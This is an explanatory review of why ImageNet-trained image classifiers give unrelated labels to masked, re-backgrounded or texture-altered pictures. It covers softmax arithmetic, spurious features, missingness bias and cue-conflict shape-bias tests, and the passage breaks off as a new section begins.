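# Why image classifiers give damaged pictures unrelated labels: spurious features, texture and colour

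## How a classifier chooses a label, and what makes a feature spurious

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. In a hypothetical example, a good classifier labels a clear photograph of a beagle "beagle". If somebody blurs, warps or covers the dog's face, the same classifier may return another breed or a label unrelated to dogs, such as "goldfish" or "syringe". Researchers have proposed several causes for these unrelated labels. The classifier may depend on the scenery that usually surrounds an object, on surface texture such as fur, on colour, or on a small part that many objects share. The rule that turns scores into a label also affects which label it returns.

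Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. But researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a much smaller set from the 2012 round of a yearly competition, as Hardt and Recht (2021) note in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Each photograph in that set has one of 1,000 labels. There are 1,281,167 photographs for training, between 732 and 1,300 per label, and another 50,000 (the validation set) for checking a finished model. The organisers took candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object.

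Researchers disagree about how accurate those labels are. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found 5 errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked the validation set with trained annotators and revised label definitions, and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. They also found that 33.3% of the photographs should have more than one label and that 3.8% contain nothing on the list, although a classifier still returns a label for them.

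### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values for each pixel. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) describes the usual next steps. A network turns the pixels into features, a final linear layer turns the features into one raw score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, called the top-1 label. Volkov and colleagues observe that top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs on which the answer matches the official label, is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition.

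A feature here is a number that rises when some visual pattern is present. A convolutional network (CNN) computes features by sliding small learned filters over the image. The first filters cover a few pixels and respond to patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones, so they cover larger areas of the image. ResNet-50, the standard example of a CNN, ends with 2,048 features. It averages each one over all positions, so the final number records how strongly a pattern appeared but not where.

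A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every patch with a weighted mix of the others, an operation called attention, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another from the first layer. Transformers and convolutional networks both do well on ordinary photographs. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs from 625 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The transformer EVA-02 matched the original label 90.13% of the time, and the convolutional EfficientNet-L2 did so 88.17% of the time. The two models also differ in size and training, so we can't tell from these figures which design is better.

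The step from features to logits is plain arithmetic. For label k, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write it as a weighted sum:

logit_k = w_k1 × f_1 + w_k2 × f_2 + … + w_kD × f_D + b_k

Here f_1 to f_D are the features, b_k is a constant, and training sets the weights w. A positive weight makes a feature count for label k, and a negative weight makes it count against it. All 1,000 labels use the same features with different weights, so damage to one feature can change many logits.

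Softmax then converts the logits z_1 to z_N into probabilities. In the form that Bendale and Boult (2015) give in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, the probability of label j is

P(j) = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Each extra point of logit multiplies a label's probability by about 2.7 relative to every other label. Adding the same amount to all the logits changes nothing, because only the gaps between them count.

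The denominator sums over every label, so the probabilities always add up to 1. A standard classifier therefore divides all its probability among the labels on its list, which has no entry for "none of these". Bendale and Boult give the example of a photograph of rocks that a classifier labelled "baseball". *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023), which addresses the same problem in radio signals, states that dividing by the sum is reasonable only if the classes cover everything that can occur.

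Bendale and Boult tested whether rejecting answers below a probability threshold would catch images that fit none of the labels. They gave AlexNet, an early CNN, 15,000 photographs from categories absent from the 2012 list and 15,000 artificial images built to fool a classifier. The threshold helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of these images had low probabilities for all labels, so many wrong answers stayed above any useful threshold. AlexNet got only 57.1% of ordinary validation photographs right, and the size of the problem may well differ in current models, but they also lack a "none of these" label.

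Multimodal language models answer questions about images in free text, so unlike standard classifiers, they can give a label outside a fixed list. When Kisel and colleagues gave several of these models all 1,000 names and instructed them to choose one, the models sometimes answered with a name that was not on the list.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier assigns an intact photograph of a dog a logit of 12 for the correct breed, 5 for goldfish, 4 for syringe, and 0 for each of the other 997 labels. Then exp(12) is about 162,755, exp(5) about 148 and exp(4) about 55, and the 997 zeros contribute 1 each. The breed's share of the total is 162,755 out of 163,955, or 99.3%.

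Suppose distorting the face lowers the breed's logit to 4.5 and leaves every other logit unchanged. Goldfish now has the highest logit, although the picture looks no more like a goldfish than it did before. Its probability is only 11.5%, because the 997 labels with logits of zero together still hold most of the probability. If the distortion also raises goldfish's logit to 10, perhaps because the warped fur now forms an orange, fish-like curve, its probability rises to 95.1%.

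| Label | Intact picture | Breed falls to 4.5 | Breed falls to 4.5, goldfish rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct breed | 99.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Goldfish | 0.09% | 11.5% | 95.1% |
| Syringe | 0.03% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Other 997 labels together | 0.6% | 77.3% | 4.3% |

Losing evidence for the original label can therefore be enough to change it, but a confident wrong label also requires evidence for the new one. In this example, that new evidence alone would not have changed the label. If the breed's score had stayed at 12 while the goldfish score was 10, the classifier would still have chosen the breed, with a probability of 87.6%.

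"Evidence for the new one" needs a careful reading, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the 997 unrelated labels had dropped from 0 to −5 along with the breed's fall, goldfish would hold about half the probability with its own logit still at 5. Negative weights can also make a label's logit rise when a feature disappears. Suppose that a feature for dog faces has the value 4 in the intact picture and a weight of −1.25 for goldfish, which lowers the goldfish logit by 5. If damage destroys the face, the feature falls to 0 and the goldfish logit rises from 5 to 10. Losing evidence of a dog has then increased the evidence for goldfish, in the only sense the formula defines, although nothing fish-like has entered the picture.

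The example also suggests why the wrong label can look arbitrary. In the intact picture, the classifier gives goldfish a probability of 0.09% and syringe 0.03%. The usual training objective depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it isn't directly affected by which of these two wrong labels ranks higher. But that ranking can decide the answer once the breed's logit falls sharply.

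### More than a hundred breeds and no "dog"

ImageNet makes matters worse for dogs because more than a tenth of its labels are for dogs, and none is simply "dog". The organisers chose the labels so that none is a broader category containing another. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test how well models separate very similar classes. Russakovsky and colleagues give the total as 120 breeds, while Hardt and Recht count 118, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The difference is probably due to how they treated animals like the dhole, the dingo and the African hunting dog, which are on the label list.

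In a second invented case, a damaged picture still resembles a dog but no longer any particular breed. The classifier gives each of 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.6%, gives goldfish 4%, and spreads the remaining 36% thinly across the other 899 labels. The breeds total 60%, but the top-1 label is goldfish, whose logit is less than 2 points above that of each breed. The probabilities still contain most of the information that the picture shows a dog, but choosing only the top label discards it.

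There is some reason to expect this pattern in practice, since related labels tend to get high scores together. Bendale and Boult report that a photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high scores for the great white shark, and they found shared responses among other sharks, whales and large fish. Dog breeds share at least as much. But splitting probability among breeds can explain only low-confidence errors. If goldfish has 95%, all the breeds together have at most 5%, so even their combined probability is far below goldfish's. An experiment can distinguish split probability from a confident error only if it reports the probabilities as well as the top-1 label.

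### Core, spurious and insufficient features

We cannot tell from the arithmetic which visual patterns contribute to the winning logit. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), a search for the features that ImageNet models use, distinguishes core features, which are always part of the object a label names, from spurious features, which are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. Its example of a spurious feature is "fingers" for the label "band aid", because photographs of sticking plasters often show a finger. For a goldfish, the fins would be core and the glass bowl spurious.

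Singla and Feizi paid online workers to classify features, and at first defined a spurious feature as one that could be absent without changing the object's label. Workers reasonably marked "limbs" as spurious for the label "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. This result was not useful, so Singla and Feizi changed the wording to ask whether the feature belongs to the object, which makes limbs core. They also give a probabilistic definition, in which the label and the spurious feature are independent once the core features are known. For example, once we know that the plaster is there, also knowing about the finger does not help us predict the label. They consider even this definition incomplete, because there may be other confounding factors.

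The revised wording specifies which features belong to an object, but not how well they identify it. Dogs have limbs, for example, but so do cats and monkeys. A feature is insufficient if it is a real part of an object but also appears on other things, so that it is not enough to identify the object. The orange colour of a goldfish and the speckles on a strawberry are also insufficient features.

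An insufficient feature can produce the same wrong label as a spurious one, but for a different reason. Suppose a classifier labels a dog "goldfish" because there is a glass bowl on the table behind it. The bowl is not part of a goldfish, so the feature is spurious, and removing the background should reveal the mistake. That test would not work if the cause were the dog's orange fur. Orange is a real feature of goldfish, but the classifier gives it far too much weight. Much of the disagreement about texture and colour concerns errors of this second kind, and calling them all "spurious" would obscure what the experiments measure.

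Neuhaus and colleagues use "spurious" more narrowly than Singla and Feizi. They call a feature correlated if it merely accompanies an object, and spurious once the classifier picks it up. It becomes harmful when it can trigger the label with the object absent, as when a picture of an empty bird feeder is labelled "hummingbird". They also describe features that accompany two labels, such as the water jet that appears with both fireboats and fountains. If one label has more training photographs with the jet, the classifier may associate the jet with that label and give that label to pictures of the other object. Using context is not an error in itself. People do it too, and a bird feeder is legitimate evidence that a small blurred bird may be a hummingbird. Below, "spurious" has Singla and Feizi's broader sense, and whether a classifier depends on a spurious feature must be tested separately.

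A single error rarely shows which feature caused it. Kisel and colleagues include a photograph whose correct labels are T-shirt, sunglasses and bubble, but both EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 label it "snorkel". The cause may be the bubble, since bubbles go with snorkels, or it may be that the sunglasses look like a diving mask. To find out, someone has to change the picture and run the classifier again.

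A corruption is damage to an image, such as blur, noise, masking or warping. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data contained rarely or not at all. Some corrupted images are out of distribution, but neither category contains the other. A clean photograph of an object that never appears in the training set is out of distribution, while mild corruptions occur in ordinary image collections. Russakovsky and colleagues found photographic filters on 13% of the test pictures that GoogLeNet, a 2014 CNN, got wrong, compared with only one of the pictures that human annotators got wrong.

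Singla and Feizi wanted to test how much models depend on particular regions of a photograph. Filling a region with black removes the feature, but it also adds a black shape of a kind absent from the training data of standard ImageNet models, so either the missing feature or the added shape could cause a wrong label. They added random noise to the region instead. This is a milder intervention than removal because it preserves much of the original content, so a classifier that keeps its label may still depend on the content under the noise.

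## Experiments that cover, delete or replace parts of the picture

Covering part of a photograph is a direct way to test whether a classifier depends on that part. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, removed more and more of the squares, and recorded how the label changed. This is the closest published experiment to the hypothetical dog with the damaged face. They compared two models of similar size, the convolutional ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called ViT-S.

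An ordinary CNN needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so Jain and colleagues painted the unwanted squares black. But ViT-S can process any number of squares, so for that model they deleted the unwanted ones instead of painting them black.

### How a flatworm became a crossword puzzle

One of the photographs shows a flatworm, and both ResNet-50 and ViT-S labelled the intact picture correctly. Jain and colleagues removed squares from it in three orders: at random, the most relevant regions first, and the least relevant regions first. They estimated relevance with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects ResNet-50's output. ResNet-50 labelled the three damaged versions "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". ViT-S labelled them either "flatworm" or "sea slug", another soft, legless animal.

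Across the whole set of intact photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the labels. When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated on a few labels unrelated to the pictures, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, a shift in predictions caused by the pixels that replace a removed region.

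For the photographs whose label had changed, Jain and colleagues used WordNet to calculate the similarity between the old label and the new one. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, so two dog breeds are close together in it, while a dog breed and a crossword puzzle are far apart. Once they had masked 25% of the image, ResNet-50's new labels were largely irrelevant to the picture, whereas those of ViT-S were still related to the original label. However, WordNet's hierarchy is based on meaning, not appearance, so a classifier that mistook a garden hose for a snake would get a low similarity even though the two look alike.

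The black squares probably act as evidence for "crossword puzzle" because their sharp, straight borders activate the CNN's edge filters. Dozens of scattered squares can greatly raise the averaged features for grids and corners while the features for the worm shrink, which raises the logits of grid-like labels.

Jain and colleagues found that very large squares caused less bias than small ones, which suggests that the pattern of the mask matters as well as the amount of missing picture. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the pile-up on a few labels, which is that masking only weakens the features, so the labels with the highest constants (b_k in the logit formula) might score highest on every photograph. They found the bias in other CNNs too, and it was much the same when they replaced black with the average ImageNet colour or with random colours. Blurring the squares reduced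 the bias, but blurred squares still contain some of the original content.

Better evidence comes from a way of removing the content without adding any black. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, call their method layer masking, and it works on an existing CNN without retraining:

1. Before each layer of filters, it fills a narrow band of the removed area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters do not meet a sharp border.
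2. After the layer, it keeps every output whose filter covered at least one visible value, and sets the rest to zero.
3. At the end, it averages each feature over the visible positions only.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with half of the squares removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi also averaged its accuracy over all amounts of masking, from none of the picture to all of it. They took their importance estimates from the maps that Singla and Feizi made for *Salient ImageNet*.

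| How they removed the squares | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When black squares covered parts of the picture, covering random parts lowered accuracy more than covering the most important parts first. The opposite would be expected if accuracy depended only on what was missing. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that important regions tend to lie together, so masking them leaves a solid patch, while random squares look like a maze or a crossword. With layer masking, removing the most important parts first did more harm, and the answers stayed spread over many more labels than with black squares. Both methods remove the same squares, so most of the damage in the random test must come from the black fill.

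Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by retraining. They trained new copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S on photographs with a random 50% of the squares removed, blacked out for ResNet-50 and deleted for ViT-S. The new ResNet-50 kept its original label on far more of the masked photographs than the standard one did, while retraining made little difference to ViT-S. So the visible squares held enough information for a ResNet-50 to use, and the standard model failed to use it because its training photographs had no blacked-out squares. Jain and colleagues caution that a retrained network is a different model, so a finding about it may not hold for the original.

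### Transformers with the same black squares

The main comparison in this experiment favours the transformer, because only the CNN had to process black squares. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for ViT-S as well. Its bias was still much lower than ResNet-50's on all three of their measures (the spread of labels, the share of photographs that kept their label, and WordNet similarity), though deleting the squares reduced it further. The unequal treatment therefore explains only part of the gap between the models.

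In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) had already tested both kinds of model on all 50,000 validation photographs with squares blacked out. With a random half of the squares black, ResNet-50 got 0.1% right. A model that labelled every photograph "maze" would get the same score, since each label applies to 50 of the 50,000 photographs. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50, got 70% right with half the squares black, and the larger DeiT-B got 37% right with 90% of them black.

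They also compared the features of intact and half-covered photographs just before the final step that produces the logits. The correlation was 0.13 for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for DeiT-B. The black squares had changed ResNet-50's features almost completely before it scored any labels. In DeiT-B, the later layers gave most of their attention to the visible squares.

Training may account for part of this difference. DeiT is usually trained with heavy augmentation (random changes to the training images). Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that common forms of augmentation fill parts of the image with grey. When they tested a ResNet-50 trained with such augmentation, masking reduced its accuracy far less. Jain and colleagues trained both of their models with the same simple augmentation, random cropping and flipping, so their appendix compares the two designs more fairly.

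The grid may help transformers too. ViT-S and DeiT cut a photograph into the same 16-pixel squares that the experimenters blacked out, so every square they process is either intact or entirely black, with no border inside it. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) used masks that don't follow this grid. It covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey dots, streaks, bars or one large sliding block. CLIP models are trained to match images with text, and they can choose a label by comparing a photograph with the label's name. The convolutional CLIP model RN50x4 and the transformer ViT-B/16 both got 34.8% of the clean photographs right.

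van Woerden and colleagues averaged accuracy over all amounts of covering and divided it by the accuracy on clean photographs. With small dots, the score was 60.0% for the transformer and 38.2% for the CNN. With the sliding block, the two were almost equal, at 74.8% and 72.2%. The transformer's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a matching grid, but it nearly disappears when the cover is a single large piece. The evidence is thin, since the dataset is private, has only about 50 photographs per vehicle, and van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation once. Newer and larger models in the same study did better. The best one scored 76.6% on average over the five kinds of cover, and its accuracy on clean photographs was 88.5%.

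Their score can also be misleading. When van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer for one transformer, its clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, while its score with small dots fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. They describe this as a loss of robustness. But multiplying each score by the corresponding clean accuracy gives an average accuracy under the dots of about 30% before and 32% after, so the score fell only because clean accuracy rose.

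Transformers can show strong missingness bias as well. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a ViT to find tumours in brain scans and then blacked out squares. In one scan the answer changed from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still in plain view. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be. They measure the bias by comparing how often each label occurs before and after masking:

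bias = Q(1) × log(Q(1)/P(1)) + … + Q(N) × log(Q(N)/P(N))

Here P(k) is the share of complete images that receive label k, and Q(k) is the share of masked images that do. Suppose the classifier labels half of the complete scans "tumor" and half "healthy", and masking changes the shares to 10% and 90%. The bias is then 0.37, using natural logarithms. The formula measures drift towards particular labels and can miss other damage. If masking instead switched equal numbers of scans from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor", the shares would stay the same and the bias would be zero, even if many answers were wrong.

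Sridhar and colleagues then corrected the classifier's logits without changing the classifier itself. They multiplied the logits by a matrix and added constants, both fitted so that a masked image would get the label the classifier had given the complete one. On several medical tasks this simple correction did about as well as retraining, or better, and they conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. That may not extend to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With 1,000 labels the matrix has a million entries, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that such a correction can overfit when there are many classes. The very low correlation that Naseer and colleagues found for ResNet-50 also suggests that much less of the original answer may remain in its logits.

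### Putting the same object somewhere else

All of these masks damage the object and its surroundings together. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad groups (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), called ImageNet-9, so confusing two dog breeds does not count as an error.

Researchers used an automatic program to cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background came from another picture in the same group, so a dog got the background of another dog picture. In Mixed-Rand, it came from a group chosen at random. Both versions have the rough edges that cutting and pasting produces, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a classifier depends on a suitable background.

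A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy was thus 6 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds suit the objects. This gap was about 8 to 14 points for the other ImageNet models and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on photographs from the nine groups. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer labels or larger size explained its models' smaller gaps, but neither accounted for much of the difference.

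But ResNet-50 had already lost 14 points when the objects were moved to suitable backgrounds, so either the cutting and pasting or the loss of each object's original setting did more harm than the mismatched scenery. Errors caused by pasting probably also inflate their estimate that a model needed the background to classify about 35% of the photographs correctly, because they counted a photograph whenever the model got the original right and the Mixed-Rand version wrong.

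Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier assign the object to the background's group. One background taken from an insect photograph made the classifier label up to 52% of the other objects as insects. These are worst cases picked from a large pool, and in unaltered photographs the background misled the model only about 3% of the time by their count.

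In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) tested individual ImageNet labels instead of broad groups. They put cut-out objects on real backgrounds from scene and texture collections, and on abstract backgrounds of white, black or random noise. The table shows the accuracy of three of their 13 models.

| Model | Unaltered | Abstract background | Real background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% |
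| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% |

ViT-L lost 18 points on real backgrounds, more than either of these CNNs, so the transformers' advantage with black squares does not extend to changes of background. Some of the losses come from poor cut-outs. Piekarek and Szyc rated how well each label's objects survive the transfer, and on the top-rated labels ViT-L lost 12.3 points and ConvNeXt-L only 4.9.

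Averages hide large differences between labels. Over all the models, accuracy on rugby balls fell from 95.6% to 15.4% on real backgrounds, and accuracy on neck braces fell from 73.7% to 0.4%, though people may also find a neck brace hard to recognise without a neck. Accuracy on Eskimo dogs rose from 41.7% to 51.9% on real backgrounds, perhaps because their usual scenery also suggests other breeds. Accuracy on cartons rose from 41.0% to 67.2% on abstract backgrounds, but the models may not have recognised cartons any better. "Carton" was one of the labels that ResNet-50 gave to many kinds of half-blackened photographs, and if the models also tend to give that label to pictures with plain backgrounds, accuracy on cartons would rise anyway.

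The size and position of the object also matter. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied both, along with the background. They report that photographers frame some kinds of object differently from others, and that this can affect how much a model relies on spurious background features.

### An elephant in the living room

Pasting an object into a picture can change the labels of things it doesn't touch. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, showed this with object detectors, models that draw a box around each object in a scene and label the boxes separately. They pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it "chair" in one. Elsewhere in the room, the detector stopped finding a cup and relabelled a chair as a couch. After they pasted a keyboard into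 another photograph, the detector labelled a hot dog "teddy bear".

To find out how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels. They counted a position as affected if the detector's original boxes and labels no longer had close enough matches in its new output. With a fairly loose standard of matching, 20.6% of positions were affected. The figure was 4.5% when they left out positions where the pasted object overlapped an original object, so most but not all of the changes involved overlap.

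Some of the effects at a distance may occur only in detectors. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and discards the weaker ones, so a change to one box can determine whether a neighbouring box is kept, and these changes can spread across the picture. Image classifiers don't have this step. Pasting also creates a kind of abrupt edge that Rosenfeld and colleagues think may be absent from the training images.

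One of their cases bears more directly on classifiers because it concerns the features behind a single label. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Rosenfeld and colleagues blacked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label was still "zebra". They then blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, and the label became "cat". When they put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout. The first two steps suggest that the other pixels in the box had caused "zebra", but the last step shows that the label also depended on what the experimenters used to fill the blacked-out area.

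### What a mask adds to the picture

The shape of a mask can reveal the object it covers. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses along its outline leaves a black shape like a pair of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested for this by cutting such masks into quarters and moving each quarter to the opposite corner, which removes the outline but keeps the masked area about the same. For sunglasses and obelisks, the results indicated that ResNet-50 was using the shape of black and grey masks to find the right label. An experimenter unaware of this would conclude that the model recognises sunglasses from the face around them.

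Masks can also cause the opposite mistake. ResNet-50 often labelled a blacked-out prairie grouse "black grouse", and a blacked-out bee-eater, a colourful bird, "kite" or "vulture". The black colour may have outweighed surroundings that supported the right label. Training with grey patches reduced the general loss of accuracy under masks, but the model still relied on mask shape for some labels.

Filling the gap with realistic content can also affect the result. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a generative model asked to fill in a dog's missing snout may draw another snout. Xiao and colleagues avoided such tools because a model might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect, so they tiled the gap with strips of the background. Even then, the size of the filled area carried some information. A model they had trained only on objects against black got about 23% of the background-only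 pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing.

These problems affect tools for explaining individual predictions. LIME, a common one, switches off regions of an image in many random combinations and scores each region by its effect on the label's logit. Jain and colleagues checked these scores by blacking out the top-scoring regions first, which should change the label sooner than blacking out random regions. For ResNet-50, blacking out random regions changed the label about as fast. Removing LIME's top-scoring regions changed the label clearly faster than removing random ones for ViT-S with deleted squares and for ResNet-50 retrained with black squares. If blacking out a dog's face changes a standard ResNet-50's label, that is weak evidence that the face mattered, since black squares elsewhere might have changed the label too.

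The most informative experiments compare two altered pictures that share the same defects, such as Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand, or whole masks with quartered ones. But even a perfect deletion would test only whether the classifier needs a region when the rest of the picture remains. If a dog's ears and its fur are each sufficient for the breed label, deleting either one leaves the label unchanged, so both look unimportant. To find out what is sufficient, an experimenter has to keep only a few pixels and remove the rest.

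## Texture, shape and colour tested against one another

Deleting a dog's face removes its fur, the outlines of its eyes and muzzle, and its colour together, so even a perfect deletion can't show which of them the classifier was using. Some researchers have tried to separate them by making pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Others have weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs and left the rest as intact as they could.

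### A cat with the skin of an elephant

CNNs did well on scrambled pictures that kept only the textures and poorly on sketches that kept only the shapes. This gave some reason to doubt the common view in the 2010s that a CNN combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects, much as people recognise things by their form. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) then tested texture and shape directly against each other in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

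The researchers started with 160 pictures of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and car. The texture picture for an animal was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it showed many copies together, such as a mass of bottles. They used only pictures that all four networks labelled correctly.

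They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface of another. It works on the features that a CNN computes:

1. The program records the CNN's features for the object picture at each position, which preserves the layout of the object.
2. For the texture picture, it records how strongly each pair of features occurs together, averaged over all positions. This keeps the surface pattern and discards the layout.
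3. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture, little by little, until the features of that picture come close to both records.

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. One such image has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave it probabilities of 63.9% for "Indian elephant", 26.4% for "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% for "black swan".

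Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images and gave them to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all CNNs trained on ImageNet. They tested 97 people over nine experiments, but only 10 did the main cue-conflict test. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. The table shows how often the networks and the people chose the shape or the texture, counting only answers that matched one of the two.

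| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another 10 people were told to ignore shape and choose by texture, but they still showed a substantial preference for shape. A CNN trained on another image collection, Open Images, had a bias towards texture similar to that of the networks trained on ImageNet. Training on restyled photographs could reverse this bias, so Geirhos and colleagues attributed it to the training data rather than the design of CNNs.

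### Glass animals and outline drawings

At about the same time, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 20 photographs of glass figurines, which have familiar shapes but unfamiliar surfaces. Half the figurines were of animals and half of manufactured objects. Neither network's top-1 label was right for any of them. The labels for the animals included "oxygen mask" for an otter, "can opener" for a polar bear, "chain" for a fox and "web site" for a goose. On average, the correct label ranked about 163rd out of 1,000.

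Many of the wrong labels were for glass or metal kitchenware, such as "water jug", so the new surface probably contributed to the errors. VGG-19 came closest with a glass grand piano, giving 20.6% to "grand piano" and 53.1% to "radio telescope". However, it failed on five more glass pianos with much the same overall shape, which suggests that some local detail in the first photograph had helped.

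Again, neither network's top label was right for any of 40 outline drawings, which people recognised easily. VGG-19's top two labels included "envelope" for 14 of the drawings and "corkscrew" for 10. Some drawings were also labelled "syringe", "hook" and "safety pin". Baker and colleagues think that thin black lines on white resemble a white envelope with writing on it. As with the black squares in the masking experiments, a feature shared by all the altered pictures led to the same few labels.

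Glass figurines and line drawings are rare in the training data, so a classifier may fail on them because they are unfamiliar as well as because they lack texture. Geirhos and colleagues had the same concern about their own silhouettes and edge drawings, and made cue-conflict images partly to avoid this problem.

In their last experiment, Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as they did for the ordinary shapes. When the overall shape was intact but the local contours were different, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer gave any correct labels. So these CNNs used the shape of small parts of an object, but not its overall shape.

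### What the shape-bias score leaves out

Researchers usually summarise a cue-conflict test with a single number:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

The formula for shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives 60 shape answers, 140 texture answers and 800 that match neither. Its shape bias is 60 / 200, or 30%. A classifier that gives 300 shape answers, 700 texture answers and no unrelated labels also has a shape bias of 30%.

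The same problem occurs in real data. Baker and colleagues also filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object and gave them to VGG-19. The top label matched the shape for 5 pictures, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. VGG-19 labelled an airplane covered in otter fur a "hatchet", with "nail" and "hook" as the next choices. From the top labels, the shape bias is 5 / 9, or 56%. But when only the probabilities of the shape and texture labels were compared, the texture label was more probable for 23 of the 40 pictures, which would make the shape bias 43%. VGG-19 therefore seems to prefer shape by one method of counting and texture by the other, and neither figure shows that most of its top labels were unrelated to both.

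The results also differed between kinds of object, which the average does not show. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that texture may be the better clue for animals, because their outline changes with their pose, and shape the better clue for furniture, because a sofa can have almost any covering.

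Geirhos and colleagues also restricted the answers to their 16 categories, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises. If a classifier's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but rabbits are not among the categories, the restricted test records "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, the top label of the CNNs they tested matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters. Some of the labels that matched neither may be near misses, such as "lemur" for grey skin, but the standard score still leaves out this most common outcome.

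### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenge the 2018 conclusion itself. They have three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

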